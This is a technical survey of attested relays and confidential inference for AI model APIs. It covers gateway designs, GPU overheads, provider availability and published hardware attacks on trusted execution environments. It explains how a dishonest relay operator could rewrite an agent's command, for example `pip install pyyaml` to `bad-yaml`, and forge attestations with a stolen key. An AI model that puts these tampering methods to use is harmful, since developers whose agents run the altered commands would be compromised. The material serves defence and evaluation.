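Larger requests take longer because the enclave has to encrypt and copy every byte. The added time was 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB one. The 400 KB request used earlier to estimate the delay in a long coding session should therefore take less than 52 milliseconds extra. With TLSNotary's proxy mode, the estimate was 12 to 24 seconds.

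Those measurements used a local stand-in for the provider. In 100 streamed answers from a real provider, AEGIS delayed the first byte by a median of 5.3 milliseconds and the first token by 19.5 milliseconds. The first-token figure is less certain because the provider's response time varied by hundreds of milliseconds. The relay completed all 300 requests in a test with OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini, and all 600 in a test with up to 16 requests at once. These were short synthetic requests, not whole coding sessions.

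AEGIS doesn't convert between providers' formats, and the prototype supports only one format for each of those three services. Claude Code uses Anthropic's own format, so the relay would need another entry before Claude Code could reach Anthropic through it. On the OpenRouter route, the guarantee ends at OpenRouter, which is itself a relay.

### How hard the code is to audit

The part of AEGIS that handles plaintext is 851 lines long, short enough for one person to read in an afternoon. To test whether coding agents could review it, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults, one at a time, each breaking one of the relay's security rules. Claude Code found all ten. Codex found eight, missing a mismatch between a destination's hostname and path, and a change that let the host control the model name in the request. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the original code.

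Ten faults are too few for a reliable detection rate, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%. The researchers also planted the faults in a minimal version of the code, and a malicious operator would try harder to hide one. The developer should run the audit over a direct connection to the provider, because a dishonest relay could change the coding agent's verdict on the relay's code.

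The 851 lines exclude other software that has to work correctly, including the Linux kernel in the enclave, the toolkit that manages its connections, the compiler and the verifier on the developer's machine. Many projects use most of these components, so a developer can benefit from other people's reviews, but a serious flaw in any component could undermine the guarantee.

By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines of its own code in the enclave, compared with 10,434 for the gateway of OpenGradient, a network that offers verifiable access to AI models. The gateway does considerably more there, including choosing the provider and handling payment.

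### Gateways that change messages inside the enclave

Most attested gateways convert or route requests as well as forward them. Customers want these features from a relay, but with them an attestation shows only that a particular program handled the messages, not that they passed through unchanged. So the developer has to know what that program does to a tool call.

Some gateways have to change the messages they relay. *Portcullis* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues) describes an enclave gateway that replaces sensitive data in a prompt before the provider sees it and restores the data in the answer. A fault in the restoring step could change a command, even if the gateway runs exactly the code it attested.

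OpenGradient's gateway runs in a Nitro enclave and uses LangChain, a software library, to send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The enclave then signs the time, a hash of the client's request and a hash of the answer. In the gateway's documentation, OpenGradient says the answer hash covers "the response content" but doesn't specify whether that includes tool calls, which is what an agent would most need to know.

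According to OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference*, a client of its private service first encrypts the request with a key that belongs to an approved enclave, then checks the signature on the answer. The client gets the key from a blockchain registry, which checked the enclave's attestation when the enclave joined. The client doesn't have to check the attestation itself, but it relies on the administrators who decide which measurements the registry approves. Xie and colleagues class OpenGradient's gateway as one that clients verify only after they have sent the request, which is no longer true of the private service.

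Phala, a company that hosts AI models in enclaves, issues a signed receipt for each response. The receipt contains a hash of the request that the gateway received and, Phala says, a separate hash of the request that the gateway sent to the provider. The two hashes can differ harmlessly because the gateway removes its own routing settings before forwarding the request. A client can recalculate the first hash from its own request, but it can check the second only by reproducing the gateway's changes exactly.

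Phala's *Trust Boundary* warns that ordinary clients don't check the attestation or the receipts. A developer who only enters the gateway's address in an agent therefore gets no verified protection, and has to use Phala's software kit or local proxy to get it. The attestation report also names the gateway's source repository and version. Phala's *Attestation Report* advises developers to compare these with a release they trust, but its *Compliance and Open Source* cautions that they are only labels that the running software declares about itself. A dishonest gateway could name an honest repository, so the developer has to compare the measurement with an independently obtained list of reviewed builds.

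Phala's gateway also checks the next server's attestation before it forwards a request. This protects more of the path but excludes providers that offer no attestation. Phala's *Attested Routing* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a model that always failed this check. The check was optional in July 2026, but Phala has since required it for every model at its main address. A developer who wants to use Claude through an attested relay needs one that accepts an ordinary provider's certificate, as AEGIS does.

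RedPill, the company whose endpoint Grigor and colleagues used, runs its whole gateway inside Intel TDX, which turns an entire virtual machine into an enclave. The gateway offers more than 250 models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. RedPill tells customers they must trust Intel, Nvidia, Phala and the published code. For a GPT or Claude model, they must also trust OpenAI or Anthropic, whose servers are outside RedPill's enclaves. RedPill instructs customers to verify the gateway after making a request, so a cautious developer would make the first request a harmless one.

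### Letting the client set the routing rules

A measurement identifies the relay's program but not the route it chose for a particular request. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, address this with a contract that the client sends with each request. The contract lists the permitted providers, models and web addresses, which of them the relay may try first, and which failures justify switching. Suppose a developer requires provider A and permits provider B only if A times out:

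| What the relay did | Does the client accept it? |
|---|---|
| Used A successfully | Yes |
| Tried A, which timed out, then used B | Yes |
| Used B without trying A | No |
| Tried A, which failed for another reason, then used B | No |

The enclave applies the contract together with the operator's own rules, so the operator can narrow the choice of routes but not widen it. When the response ends, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the token counts, the expected price and a hash of the response. The operator can add providers or change prices without changing the enclave's code, whereas with AEGIS a new destination requires a new image and therefore a new measurement.

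This flexibility means there is a larger program to audit, since the enclave has to build each provider's request, interpret the contract and calculate the bill. In a test without an enclave, on a single computer with a simulated provider, the whole mechanism added 0.44 milliseconds at the 95th percentile and lowered the maximum throughput by about a fifth. A version in a Nitro enclave completed 30 live requests, but each had only one permitted route, so the switching rules have not yet been tested against a real provider's failures.

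| Relay | What happens to messages inside the enclave | When the client checks |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Bodies pass through unchanged | Before sending |
| Wang and Tian | The relay builds the provider's request under the client's contract | Before sending, and again at the end |
| OpenGradient's private service | The relay chooses a provider and converts the request | Encrypts to a registered key, then checks a signature |
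| Phala | The relay chooses a server and removes its own settings | Only with Phala's kit or proxy |
| RedPill | The relay routes requests to many providers | After a request |

### What the developer still has to trust

An attested relay stops the operator from secretly changing a command, but several other parties still can. The provider can also send a harmful response or run a cheaper model. Evidence about the model itself requires more from the provider, such as running the model in an enclave too.

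The enclave identifies the provider by its TLS certificate, so it depends on the public certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates for websites. If one of them wrongly issued a certificate for a provider's domain, the relay's operator could use it to impersonate the provider, because the host carries all of the enclave's traffic. Pinning the provider's key in the enclave would prevent this, but when the provider replaced its key, the relay would stop working until the operator released a new image and customers accepted its measurement.

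The cloud platform isolates the enclave and signs the attestation, so the developer has to trust AWS, or Intel for TDX, not to sign a false one. Xie and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover attacks that exploit hardware flaws or physical access to the machine. The host can also see the size and timing of messages, which may reveal something about their content.

The relay's operator has to adopt the system voluntarily, and an operator who profits from tampering won't adopt it. So attestation helps customers only if they refuse relays that can't provide it. As with sign-c, the developer also has to get the verifier from a source independent of the operator.

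## Running the model inside attested hardware

In attested inference, a provider runs the model inside attested hardware so that clients can check which software and weights produced an answer. Companies usually sell this as "confidential" or "private" inference, because the same hardware hides customers' prompts from the operator.

Attested inference can also protect against relays. If the client encrypts its request to a key that exists only inside the attested machine, relays cannot read the request, and the machine can detect any change they make to it.

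### From the weights to one answer

Suppose a developer's agent uses a model with downloadable weights through a reseller, and the company that hosts the model runs it in attested hardware. The evidence builds up in this order:

1. The hosting company starts a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough for a whole operating system. The processor measures the software that it loads, including the serving program, which receives requests and runs the model.
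2. The virtual machine connects to a graphics processor (GPU) in confidential mode. The GPU signs a report on its own state, and the two set up an encrypted link.
3. The serving program loads the weights and compares their hash with one in its measured configuration.
4. The virtual machine creates a key pair. The private key stays inside, and a hash of the public key goes into the attestation.
5. A verifier on the developer's machine checks the attestation, encrypts the request so that only this virtual machine can read it, and sends it through the reseller.
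6. The model writes `pip install pyyaml`, and the serving program encrypts the response before it leaves the virtual machine.

An attested relay doesn't need step 2, because forwarding messages takes only an ordinary processor. A large model runs on GPUs, which are separate devices, and data normally travels to them unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes Nvidia's confidential mode, in which the hardware encrypts the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs. The client can then check two signed documents, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU.

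| Link | What the client checks | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | The processor maker's signature, and that debugging is off | The operator edits the answer in memory |
| GPU in confidential mode | Nvidia's signature on the GPU's report, and that the mode is on | The operator changes data on its way to or from the GPU, so the computation is wrong |
| Measured serving software | The measurement matches a build that someone has reviewed | The program adds instructions to the request or rewrites the answer |
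| Hash of the weights | The hash belongs to the named model | Another model answers |
| Key created inside the enclave | The attestation names the key that the client is using | A relay shows a genuine attestation and answers the request itself |
| Encrypted session or signed response | The response decrypts correctly, or the signature covers this request and this response | A relay alters the response or replays an old one |

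The client doesn't have to check the GPU's report if the virtual machine can't start serving until it has checked the report. But the developer then needs to know that the measured software includes this check.

Some AI chips have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a way to attach such a chip to an enclave on the main processor, but warns that this isn't fully secure because data travels to the chip unencrypted.

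### Which model did the enclave load?

A measurement of the serving software may not identify the model. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave contains a general program that loads whatever weights it receives, so the same measurement can apply to many models. A dishonest host could load a small model into a genuine enclave. To rule this out, the attestation also has to include a hash of the weights.

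The files for a model with 72 billion two-byte weights take up 144 GB. The host can split the files into blocks and combine the blocks' hashes into one, as a transparency log does with its entries. The measured configuration contains only the combined hash, and the virtual machine can check each block as it loads it.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, compute their hash and compare it with the attested hash. If the host has rounded the weights to save memory, the rounded files have a different hash. Someone has to repeat the rounding from the original files, or the developer has to trust whoever published the rounded version.

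A provider of a closed model can publish a hash of the weights without revealing them, but customers can't compute the hash themselves. They can still check that today's answers come from the same weights as last week's. If an outside evaluator tested a model with that hash, they can also check that they are getting the same model. They can't use the hash to check whether the provider named the weights correctly.

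Closed weights also have to reach the enclave without the hosting company copying them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this procedure:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores the key on a separate key server.
2. The enclave opens a secure connection to the key server and sends an attestation containing a temporary public key.
3. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key to the temporary key and sends it back.
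4. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its own memory.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the same principle for its cloud software: a proprietary model stays locked until attestation succeeds. This check protects the model's owner. Customers learn nothing from it unless they also receive the attestation and can find out what the measured program does.

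### Services that encrypt to the enclave

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, runs models that are too large for Apple's phones and computers. Apple publishes each version of the server software in a public log, and a customer's device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements appear in that log. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls this design the state of the art and proposes an open version that runs on ordinary enclaves, since Apple's version depends on Apple's own chips.

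Google and Meta announced similar systems in 2025. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. According to *OpenPcc*, Google's guarantees are hard to verify because the code is closed and Google provides no compiled program to inspect. Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp. It uses Nvidia's confidential GPUs, and an outside organisation keeps the log of approved software.

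Apple, Google and Meta designed these systems to connect their own apps to their own models. The company that runs the server also writes the app that checks it, so the customer relies on that company to check honestly. A developer using an agent could get the verifier from someone else, but would need a service that accepts an agent's requests.

Several companies that host open-weight models offer this. Tinfoil says it encrypts data directly to the GPU running the model and gives each model its own confidential GPU. Privatemode, a German service, supplies a local proxy that checks the attestation and encrypts each request. Chutes combines confidential hardware with an OpenAI-compatible interface. Agar's *Private AI inference* explains that Chutes' end-to-end encryption is optional and covers only some workloads. A developer therefore has to make sure the agent is using that encryption.

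A relay may still be able to interfere with a conversation when the service encrypts its text. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a fault that a researcher known as KTibow found in Venice, a reseller of private inference. The client sends a key with each request, and the enclave uses that key to encrypt the answer. But the key travels in a header outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites that header on every request. Anyone who controls that server could insert their own key and read the answer.

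They could probably change the answer as well. Anyone can encrypt to a public key, so unless the enclave also signed the answer, the server could decrypt the answer, replace the package name in a command and encrypt the result to the customer's real key. KTibow also reported that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the whole conversation. This would leave the customer's text intact but change the request the model answers.

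A session prevents both attacks if it covers the whole request and the client and enclave agree on the keys for both directions, as in TLS. The header problem was easy to overlook. Four volunteer code reviews since March 2026, including one by Miller, had missed it.

### Services that sign a receipt

According to Phala's *Private Inference*, each signed receipt comes with a reference to the attested session between the gateway and the machine that ran the model. That connection and the one from the client to the gateway each use a TLS key that appears in a hardware report.

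The gateway's signature proves only what the gateway handled. To connect the answer to a model, the client has to follow the session reference, check the second machine's attestation and find the hash of the model's weights there. Phala uses the same format for models hosted by six other companies, including Tinfoil and Privatemode.

| | Encrypted session with the model's enclave | Signed receipt |
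|---|---|---|
| Can an ordinary relay read the messages? | No | Yes, unless the client also encrypts them |
| When can the agent safely run a command? | Once the complete command has arrived and passed its check | Once the receipt has arrived and passed its check |
| Can a relay convert the response to another format? | No | Only if the client can reverse the conversion before checking |
| Can an auditor check the answer later? | No | Yes, with the receipt and the saved attestation |

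Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype from Stanford in which the client and the enclave agree on a shared secret, then exchange messages that they encrypt, sign and protect against replay. Nobody has audited its code, and the researchers released it only for measuring speed.

### How much throughput the hardware costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with confidential mode on and off, using one computer with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in showing low overhead, but they report the unfavourable results too. Throughput here means the total number of tokens the server produces per second for all its users.

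| Model and software | GPUs | Input / output tokens | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | Not stated | 64 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 | 1,024 / 256 | 1 to 32 | At most 0.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 4 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 32 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 8 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 32 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 8 | 1,024 / 256 | 32 | 14.4% |
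| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 8 | 32,768 / 2,048 | 16 | None measurable |

The paper's main conclusion is that a well-configured server loses 1% to 3%. That range fits long answers better than agents, because the loss was largest for short answers, and a coding agent typically sends a long conversation and gets back a short tool call.

In a separate set of tests, each answer was 256 tokens long and the server handled 32 requests at once. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 9.0% of its throughput with 4,000 tokens of input and 14.5% with 32,000. Qwen3.5-397B, which the researchers split across the GPUs differently, lost 11.1% with the shorter input and only 1.9% with the longer. The researchers had turned off two features that speed up serving, so a commercial server would probably lose less. Even with a 14.5% loss, the operator needs only about 17% more GPUs to handle the same traffic.

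Results on the older H100 GPU are less favourable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single rented GPU:

| Model | Requests sent per second | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 1,459 tokens/s | 1,239 tokens/s | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 | 994 tokens/s | 820 tokens/s | 17.5% |

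(The paper gives the losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, but it divides the difference by the lower figure.)

Wang and colleagues also report that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token in confidential mode. These figures are a poor guide to normal use. With Mistral-7B, the average wait was 280 seconds in ordinary mode and 341 seconds in confidential mode. Requests probably spent most of that time in a queue, since the same GPU could complete only about 1.5 requests per second in another test. Qwen3-30B-A3B also reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. The paper doesn't give the prompt lengths or examine the causes of the slowdown.

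A single user may not notice any slowdown from attested hardware if the server isn't overloaded. Hazy Research measured less than 1% added delay for Qwen-32B on an H100 with about 8,000 tokens of input.

### Where the overhead arises

Confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. It slows communication, and Asad and Grunseid traced the cost to a few places.

The processor directs the GPU by sending it commands, and each encrypted command takes about 12 microseconds longer. A common serving program, vLLM, sends about 185 commands for every step in which the model writes one more token for each user. The extra time per step should therefore be

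185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In a test of Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at once, the average step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, close to this estimate. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a series of commands and sending it as one. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them as one recording.

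The 39% loss for Qwen3-8B has a different cause. The GPU normally starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied back to the CPU. In confidential mode, the standard software makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate worker, along with other changes, cut the loss on a single GPU to below 1%. Hosts with identical hardware may therefore report very different overheads if their software differs.

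When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange. This slows their connections by about 10% to 18%, and better software can't remove that slowdown. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the input, so a long answer spreads the delay over more tokens. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

Loading a model is much slower too. In one test, data reached the GPU at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it. At those speeds, a 144 GB model would take 41 seconds to load instead of about 3. This hardly matters if the model stays in memory for weeks, but it slows down a host that keeps switching between models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested such a host on an H100 and found that throughput was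 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode.

### Availability for closed frontier models

In September 2026, Ansari reported in *Beyond Training* that none of the four vendors studied offered attested inference through its model API. Google and Amazon rent out confidential machines, but customers couldn't call Gemini or the models on Amazon Bedrock inside one. OpenAI and Anthropic documented no such service. Ansari concluded that the vendors' product decisions, rather than missing technology, were holding attested inference back, and expected that a regulator could require it within two to three years.

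OpenAI has since started to offer attested inference. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, the company presented the feature on September 29, 2026, and Sam Altman announced on November 25 that a small group of customers was testing it. OpenAI processes their prompts in attested environments and says that others can independently verify the security of these environments. The product is in alpha and has no published price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026).

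| Provider | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | In testing with selected customers since November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Published a research design in 2025 |
| Google and Amazon | Confidential machines for rent, but not through their model APIs as of September 2026 |
| Cohere | Added to its single-customer service in September 2026 |
| Tinfoil, Privatemode, Phala, Chutes | Available for open-weight models |

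OpenAI presents the feature as a way to keep customers' data from its own staff. To use it as proof of where a command came from, an agent would need to check the attestation itself and have either a session that ends inside the enclave or a signature made there. It would also need a commitment to the weights as evidence of which model answered, since even complete privacy doesn't establish that.

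Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* shows how a system can protect confidentiality without guaranteeing integrity. It describes a small trusted program, the loader, that decrypts prompts and weights and passes them to the AI chips. Most of the serving software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without exposing the data. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build system has signed. Because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, Anthropic would also rely on its cloud providers for some of the protection.

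In that design, a separate API server decrypts, processes and re-encrypts each request before passing it on, and the answer returns through the same server. An attacker who controlled the API server could change a command after the model had written it, and the loader's attestation would not reveal the change. The design also has a key server, rather than the customer, check the loader. For an agent to rely on this design, Anthropic would have to attest the API server too, or let the client encrypt directly to the loader. Anthropic called the work early research and said it was too soon to predict what features might come of it.

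A newer Anthropic product, announced in September 2026, gives business customers control of their stored data. 凤凰网 reports that the data stays in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and that Anthropic charges nothing extra. This control doesn't let an agent check whether an answer is the model's unaltered output.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to release the full serving software as open source so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. The release would also help customers who care about integrity, because they could connect the measurement to code they can read.

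Providers have a stronger motive to adopt attested inference than to sign their responses, because attested inference also protects their model weights from theft. Anthropic lists this protection as one of its two main reasons for the research. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027.

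Providers also want to detect misuse, which is harder when their staff can't read the conversations. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that confidential computing can support safety checks as well as privacy. Automated checks could run inside the attested environment, but they would add to the software the customer has to trust. If a check can block or replace an answer, the customer needs to know what that check does to tool calls.

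So far, attested inference handles only a small share of traffic. Miller estimates that hosts using it carried at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. Phala alone received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter until the traffic stopped on November 11, 2026. OpenRouter had apparently disconnected Phala and two other hosts after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and found that someone had tried to use them.

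## How trusted hardware has been broken, and what attestation leaves out

Attested relays and attested inference protect a developer only if the processor can keep data secret from the people who run the server. Intel and AMD design their server enclaves for guarded data centres and don't guarantee protection against attackers with physical access. But a developer who distrusts a relay needs protection from its operator, who may own the server and can open the case at any time.

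An attestation doesn't show which of these situations applies. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that an attestation certifies the processor model, the firmware version and the software loaded at startup, but contains no evidence of where the machine is.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A processor encrypts an enclave's data before storing it in the server's memory modules. An attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to observe or disrupt the encrypted traffic.

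Observing encrypted memory is useful because servers encrypt it deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes "yes", "no" and "yes" to one address, and the ciphertexts are 9f, 41 and 9f. An observer who knows the first value can work out the third without the encryption key. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger protection. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up that stronger protection on servers to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

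Researchers have published four attacks of this kind since September 2025. In the table, SGX is Intel's older technology for isolating a single program, and SEV-SNP is AMD's equivalent of Intel TDX.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of parts | Processors affected | Did it extract an attestation key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Yes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel says it could |
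| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, on Intel |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | No, and it didn't need one |

An earlier estimate put the cost of equipment for these attacks at around $170,000. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap researchers used second-hand electronics. Chuang and colleagues did the same in TEE.fail, their attack on newer DDR5 servers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer who builds a blockchain on this hardware, WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

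Battering RAM observes what the processor reads and also changes it. KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, says the attack needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), an attacker can use it on AMD servers to replay another virtual machine's state and so bypass the attestation measurements.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits a different weakness. The processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that the contents are current. The researchers built a board that makes a memory module silently discard a write, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, they used this to replace the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one, and the genuine hardware signed the false measurement.

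In TDX's default mode, an attacker could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore it afterwards, leaving its attestation unchanged. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

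### What a stolen attestation key allows

Suppose a dishonest operator advertises a relay that runs audited code on Intel TDX. The operator has extracted the attestation key from one TDX server but actually runs an ordinary program that swaps package names. When a developer's verifier connects, the program sends this:

```
measurement:       7fb5c55b...  // copied from the audited relay
nonce:             91c4e07a...  // the random value the verifier just sent
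certificate hash:  3d20b6f8...  // the ordinary program's own certificate
signature:         ...          // made with the stolen key, leads back to Intel
```

Every check succeeds. Even the certificate hash is correct, because the program holds that certificate's private key. The verifier releases the request, the model writes `pip install pyyaml`, and the program changes the package to `bad-yaml`. If the relay issues receipts, the program can sign one for the altered command, and an auditor would later accept it.

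One stolen key can forge attestations for any number of computers, none of which needs an enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that Intel rated "UpToDate", its most trusted status, so even a verifier that requires current firmware would accept the forgeries. DDRop is harder to use at scale because the attacker needs a separate board for each machine.

The forged attestations also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but the client relies on the virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications built with Phala's software, one of them an interface to a language model, and both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any hardware protection. A host could use the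 same method to serve a cheaper model while reporting the hash of an expensive one.

### How Intel and AMD responded

Intel (2025) replied that WireTap and Battering RAM are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and that it would not list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel took the same position on the newer attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a processor update can't change the memory encryption, so existing servers will probably stay vulnerable.

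Intel recommends an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it also prevents DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines. But an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine in this mode, as a dishonest relay operator would want to do.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when a customer rents a server from a large cloud company and trusts its physical security, but much less so when the suspect is the machine's owner. De Meulemeester and colleagues also point out that the industry presents confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider.

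### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks use the hypervisor (the program that runs a server's virtual machines) or other software with similar privileges, so nobody has to open the server's case.

- *Mior* (2026) disrupts the startup of AMD's protections. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.
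- *SKYFALL* is a side-channel attack, meaning that it infers secrets from traces the processor leaves behind, in this case in its cache. Privileged software can use it to recover data from a protected virtual machine.

Processor makers can often fix such flaws with an update, which they can't do for the memory-bus attacks. But a seed that someone has already copied stays exposed after the update. SKYFALL mainly threatens secrecy, although it would also threaten integrity if the recovered data included a signing key.

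### Gaps that need no broken hardware

Attestation offers no protection if the measured code is malicious, and some cloud platforms make it impossible to check all of that code against its source. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the compiled firmware for its confidential virtual machines but not the source, so outsiders can't rebuild it.

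The host also supplies configuration tables, which can contain small programs that the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to private memory. Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables. So a developer could approve a virtual machine's firmware and application while the host adds code through the tables.

Old firmware is a problem even when the attestation reports its version accurately, because the verifier has to decide which versions to accept. A strict rule rejects honest hosts that are slow to update, and a lenient one admits machines with known flaws. Relying on the manufacturer's rating doesn't fully solve this, since SGX machines with flaws disclosed in 2022 kept their trusted status for months, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

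The certificate hash stops a dishonest server from forwarding another machine's attestation, but there are more elaborate versions of this attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. With all seven, a client could check a legitimate server and still end up encrypting its data to a malicious one. Affected systems included Meta's Private Processing.

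*TEE Anchor* argues, less pessimistically, that when the attestation includes the certificate hash, forwarding works only if the certificate's private key or the attestation key has leaked. If that is right, the hash stops an ordinary dishonest relay but not an operator who has carried out one of the memory-bus attacks.

Checks also go out of date. In AEGIS, the verifier checks the enclave once per session. If a firmware update changes the machine's state an hour later, nobody can recall the data already released, as *Two-Way Confidential VMs* notes. An agent can't undo a command it has already run, either. More frequent checks would shorten the time a change goes unnoticed, but they wouldn't reveal the switch to debug mode that DDRop allows, because the attestation stays the same.

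An attacker needs none of these techniques if the client never checks the attestation. Xie and colleagues count the verifier as part of the trusted computing base for this reason. Some customers leave the check to a cloud company's verification service, such as Microsoft Azure Attestation, and rely on that service's signature instead of checking the hardware's evidence themselves.

### What message sizes and timing reveal

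Encryption hides the text of a message but normally leaves its length visible. Streaming makes this more revealing, because many services encrypt each piece of an answer separately. If the model writes "The tests need PyYAML" in five pieces, an observer might see messages whose lengths correspond to this:

| Piece | `The` | ` tests` | ` need` | ` Py` | `YAML` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

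Each message also contains some formatting, but if its length is constant, the observer can subtract it. Many short phrases fit the pattern 3, 6, 5, 3, 4. A longer answer has fewer plausible matches, and an observer who knows the subject can use a language model to rank them. The pauses between messages provide further clues.

AEGIS has this limit too, since its operator can see the size and timing of each encrypted record.

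This harms secrecy but not integrity. An operator who guesses that the next command is `pip install pyyaml` still can't change the package name. At most, the sizes could help the operator choose when to cut the connection.

Padding every message to the same size would hide the lengths of the pieces. Padding each piece to 64 bytes would increase an answer of 500 four-character pieces from about 2 KB to 32 KB, which is still small. Hiding the timing is more noticeable, because the server has to send pieces in batches or at fixed intervals, which delays the text.

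An attested relay can't solve this problem unless the provider pads its messages too. The relay's host also carries the connection between the enclave and the provider, so if only the developer's side were padded, the host could still see the original sizes on the provider's side.

### Proving where the machine is

Several schemes try to show that an attested machine is in the possession of a known organisation. Most rely on a unique identifier that the manufacturer gives each processor. The organisation signs the identifiers of its own machines, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation is one of those signed.

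This check works even against a stolen attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. A key extracted from an attacker's own machine would identify a processor that no trusted organisation has signed for.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Its owner | Intel processors only |
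| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors only, and not open to other organisations |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Still a prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The data centre, using a separate security chip or a virtual version of one | A signed report from the chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations together | Adding a machine requires costly inspection and a majority vote |

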